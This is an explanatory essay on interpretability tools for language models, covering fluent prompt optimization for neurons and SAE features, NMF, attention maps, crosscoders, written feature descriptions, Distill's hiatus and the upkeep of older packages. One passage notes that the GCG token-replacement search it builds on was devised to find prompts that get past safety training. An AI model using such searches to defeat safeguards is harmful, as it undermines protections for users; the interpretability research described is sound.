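Synthesized images were the main display in Building Blocks, the activation atlases and Microscope, but current language-model interfaces show real passages instead. Neuron groups fitted to each input, attention maps, dataset slices and the preference for pictures over words have also become rarer or changed role. Some of these ideas work badly for text, while others declined because the people, money or software behind them moved elsewhere.

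### Synthesized examples

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change gradually. One workaround is to adjust the tokens' vectors as if they were pixels, then replace each vector with the nearest real token. But the real tokens may activate the neuron only weakly, as Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024).

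Their own method works with real tokens throughout. It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training. GCG uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try:

estimated change = g · (e_new − e_old)

Here g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the vector at one position, and e_new and e_old are the vectors of the new and old tokens. Suppose g is (0.5, 0.2) and the current token is "cat", with the vector (1, 0). The estimated effect of replacing it with "dog" (2, 1) is 0.7, and with "kilogram" (5, −1) it is 1.8. The estimate for "kilogram" is less reliable, because a gradient describes small changes and "kilogram" is about three times as far from "cat" as "dog" is. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of promising replacements and keeps the best.

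Left to itself, such a search tends to produce gibberish. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text:

score = a − λc

where a is the activation, c is the average of −log p over the prompt's tokens, p is the probability the model gives each token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two of their prompts for a neuron in Pythia-12B show the effect:

| Prompt | a | c | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 1 |
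|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| A jumble of fragments ending in "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

No single λ suits every neuron, so the program keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ, and the user chooses among the results. It runs for 300 rounds and makes 32 variants of each prompt per round.

The neuron in the table responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues found that it also fires on the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" activate it strongly. A search of ordinary text would rarely find such phrases. Synthesized prompts about as probable as ordinary text activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the top-activating passages from 500 million tokens.

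The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different random starting points, because the search often got stuck on a prompt that no single replacement could improve. The strongest prompts also didn't show everything the neuron responded to, since many unrelated texts activated it up to about 5. For a neuron in layer 3, the prompts mixed numbered lists, words such as "nodal" and the word "depending", and the researchers couldn't work out what the neuron did.

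*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addressed the problem of the prompt search getting stuck. The method first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them by replacing tokens. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. On 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70 percent of features and than Thompson's method for 79 percent.

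They also tested how well the gradient picks replacement tokens in GCG. Tokens with the best gradient estimates were only slightly more likely than others on the shortlist to raise the activation, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large gains.

Three people, one of them an author, then rated prompts for 60 features on a scale from "no discernible pattern" to an obvious pattern that matched the real examples. Cardoso and colleagues' prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Penalizing improbable text in GCG did not clearly change its ratings, which casts doubt on the need for fluent prompts. But the raters had already seen a description of each feature and its top passages, so they could recognize a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering one.

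Computing time is another obstacle to using optimization for a catalogue. Each search took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so the more than 50 million units on Neuronpedia would take about 127 years. By contrast, one pass through a collection of texts can find top-activating examples for thousands of units at once. Optimization makes more sense for studying a few units closely, or a combination of them. For example, Cardoso and colleagues' program combined a feature about the Marvel films with one about magnets and produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

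The main catalogues leave out synthesized examples for good technical reasons, but research on them continues. *ContextBench* (2025) offers a standard test for methods that produce them and argues that SAE features are more precise targets than neurons. For image models, synthesized examples are still used in their original form, as in the 2026 activation atlases of cancer tissue.

### Groups fitted to each input

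Building Blocks and Ecco grouped neurons with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which fits its groups to a single photograph or text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a dictionary of features fixed during training. NMF can therefore adapt to an unusual text for which the SAE has no suitable feature, and it needs little enough computation to run in a notebook.

However, a name that a user gives to an NMF group doesn't carry over to the next text. A dictionary learned once is the better choice for a public catalogue, because people can name a feature, search for it, test it on new texts and share a link to it.

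Cardoso and colleagues chose to test their method on SAE features partly because the resources already existed. Training SAEs takes far more computing than factorizing one table, but Google's Gemma Scope project has released trained SAEs for Gemma 2, and Neuronpedia supplies statistics and examples for their features.

Grouping for a single input has come back in another form. Monitor groups neurons with similar descriptions when a user selects part of a reply, and Anthropic put together the Texas group in its Dallas example for one attribution graph. The members of these groups stay the same across prompts, so a user can look up each one separately, but each group applies only to the prompt at hand.

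### Attention maps as the main display

Attention maps have lost their central place partly because they show where a head draws information from but not what it does with it, which was the main issue in the 2019 debate. They also grow quickly with the length of the text. In a GPT-style model, one head has 55 attention weights for a ten-token sentence and 500,500 for a 1,000-token prompt. A display that draws a line for each weight works much better for the short sentences shown in 2019 than for a long chatbot conversation.

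BertViz now lets users choose which layers to display and, in its model view, which heads. This makes the display manageable, but users have to know beforehand which heads are worth looking at.

Attention displays are far from abandoned, though, as HeadVis on Neuronpedia shows. They have become one specialized view among several.

### Slices and model comparison

The Language Interpretability Tool still offers dataset slices and side-by-side comparison, but both are less prominent in tools such as Monitor, where a user investigates one reply from one model.

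Slices are most useful when every example has a correct answer. A program can calculate a sentiment classifier's accuracy on sarcastic reviews, but an open question put to a chatbot has no single right answer. For a chatbot, someone first has to decide what counts as a failure, then find or write enough examples of it.

Comparing two models' internals is harder than comparing their answers. Two sentiment classifiers use the same labels, "positive" and "negative", but neuron 400 in one generally doesn't correspond to neuron 400 in the other. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the two models have the same problem, because each learns its own list of features.

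The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024 as a relative of the SAE, deals with this by learning one list of features for both models. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has a length of 2 in a chat model and 0.1 in the model it was trained from, the feature belongs mainly to the chat model. An interface can sort features by this difference and show the passages on which they fire, so the user sees what may have changed in training without choosing a slice in advance. But the lengths depend on how well the crosscoder has learned its features, so an apparent difference still has to be tested on the two models themselves.

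Researchers have also applied slices to features instead of examples. Cardoso and colleagues sorted features by how often they fire, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer stretches of text. They sampled from every combination of these properties in six layers. The results for each layer showed that GCG did well in the early layers but did worse than a gradient-free method in the last ones, which an overall average would have hidden.

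### Pictures before words

In 2018, the argument for showing pictures instead of words was that a label such as "floppy ear" loses detail. Labels still lose detail, but people can't take in passages of text at a glance as they can pictures. A Neuroscope page has 20 passages of 1,024 tokens each. For a model with as many neurons as GPT-2 XL, reading every page in full would mean reading about 6.3 billion tokens. Even someone who read only the highlighted parts would need a way to decide which neurons to open.

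A short, searchable description gives them one. Activation atlases had already used class labels to help people interpret the pictures, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that a full atlas can be overwhelming at first.

In 2018 there was also no widely available model that could write a plausible description of an arbitrary neuron, so the realistic alternatives were human labour or a fixed list of labels. By 2023 GPT-4 could write hundreds of thousands of descriptions, though most scored poorly.

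Users now find a unit through its written description, but they still need real examples to check that description. Examples provide much of the evidence about a unit, though they aren't always enough on their own. Cardoso and colleagues wrote the descriptions for their raters themselves because the patterns behind some features were hard to infer from the top passages.

### Distill's hiatus

Distill stopped accepting new work as a regular journal on July 2, 2021. Its notice, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), announced a one-year break that might be extended indefinitely. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021.

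Burnout among the volunteer editors was one reason. On some early articles they had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, writing and presentation, on top of their regular jobs. They also had to accept or reject articles by people they were mentoring. Few people had the skills and interest to make interactive articles, so the editors wrote many of them, which led to complaints that they were using the journal to promote their own work.

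The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had founded it so that explanations and interactive articles would count as real scientific publications. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions would value a good article wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones remained unconvinced even by journal publication. In their view, the obstacle for authors was the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that such an article required. They recommended that authors publish on their own websites and kept the Distill template available for this.

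The interactive article therefore ended for reasons other than lost reader interest or technical failure. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) found no successor to Distill as a publication, but Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread continues much of its style. Chris Olah, who helped draft the hiatus notice, has written for both. The Thread is close to the self-publication that Distill recommended. But a company can pay people for work that Distill's editors did in their spare time, and authors without that support still face the same amount of work.

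### Packages and websites

BertViz is the best maintained of the older notebook tools. It had five numbered releases from February 2021 to April 2022, followed by a long quiet period. As of April 2025, its public code had last changed in August 2023. The latest release, 1.4.1, probably dates from June 2025, and a tracker of public code lists a change on January 8, 2026. The package had one maintainer and about 3,100 downloads a week.

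Its design helps explain why it has lasted. The head and model views need only a model's tokens and attention weights, so they can work with new models however those models are built. Users can also save a display as a separate web page and open it in a browser without reloading the model.

Ecco is still available to install, but Alammar's project page describes it as an alpha release that isn't ready for production. The latest version, 0.1.2, seems to date from around the beginning of 2022, judging by the software listed in its upload record. The changelog on the project page stops in November 2020. Ecco reads activations from inside the model, so it is more likely than BertViz to break when the libraries it relies on change. Running it in 2026 may require older versions of those libraries, and it probably won't support recent models.

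Lucid can still be installed, but it depends on TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine learning framework that isn't fully compatible with its successor. The notebooks that once let anyone reproduce a figure from Building Blocks with a click now need an old software environment or rewritten code.

Microscope, Neuroscope and OpenAI's 2023 viewer avoid this problem for visitors because a browser only has to display stored results. But visitors depend on each site's owner to keep it online, and the sites have no numbered releases to show whether anyone still maintains them. These are the last known milestones: OpenAI added CLIP to Microscope in March 2021, Neuroscope dates from 2022, and OpenAI disclosed the error in its GPT-2 activations in August 2023. It is uncertain whether all three sites still work fully in 2026.

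The contents of a catalogue can outlast its website if the owner releases them. When OpenAI announced *Microscope*, it encouraged people to reuse the images and noted that the networks and visualizations were already open source. People could use data from Neuroscope and the 2023 viewer through Neuronpedia, without either original site.

Neuronpedia combines both approaches, since it is a hosted site that a research group can also run itself. A group with its own copy can keep using it if the public site closes, but someone in the group has to keep the software running.
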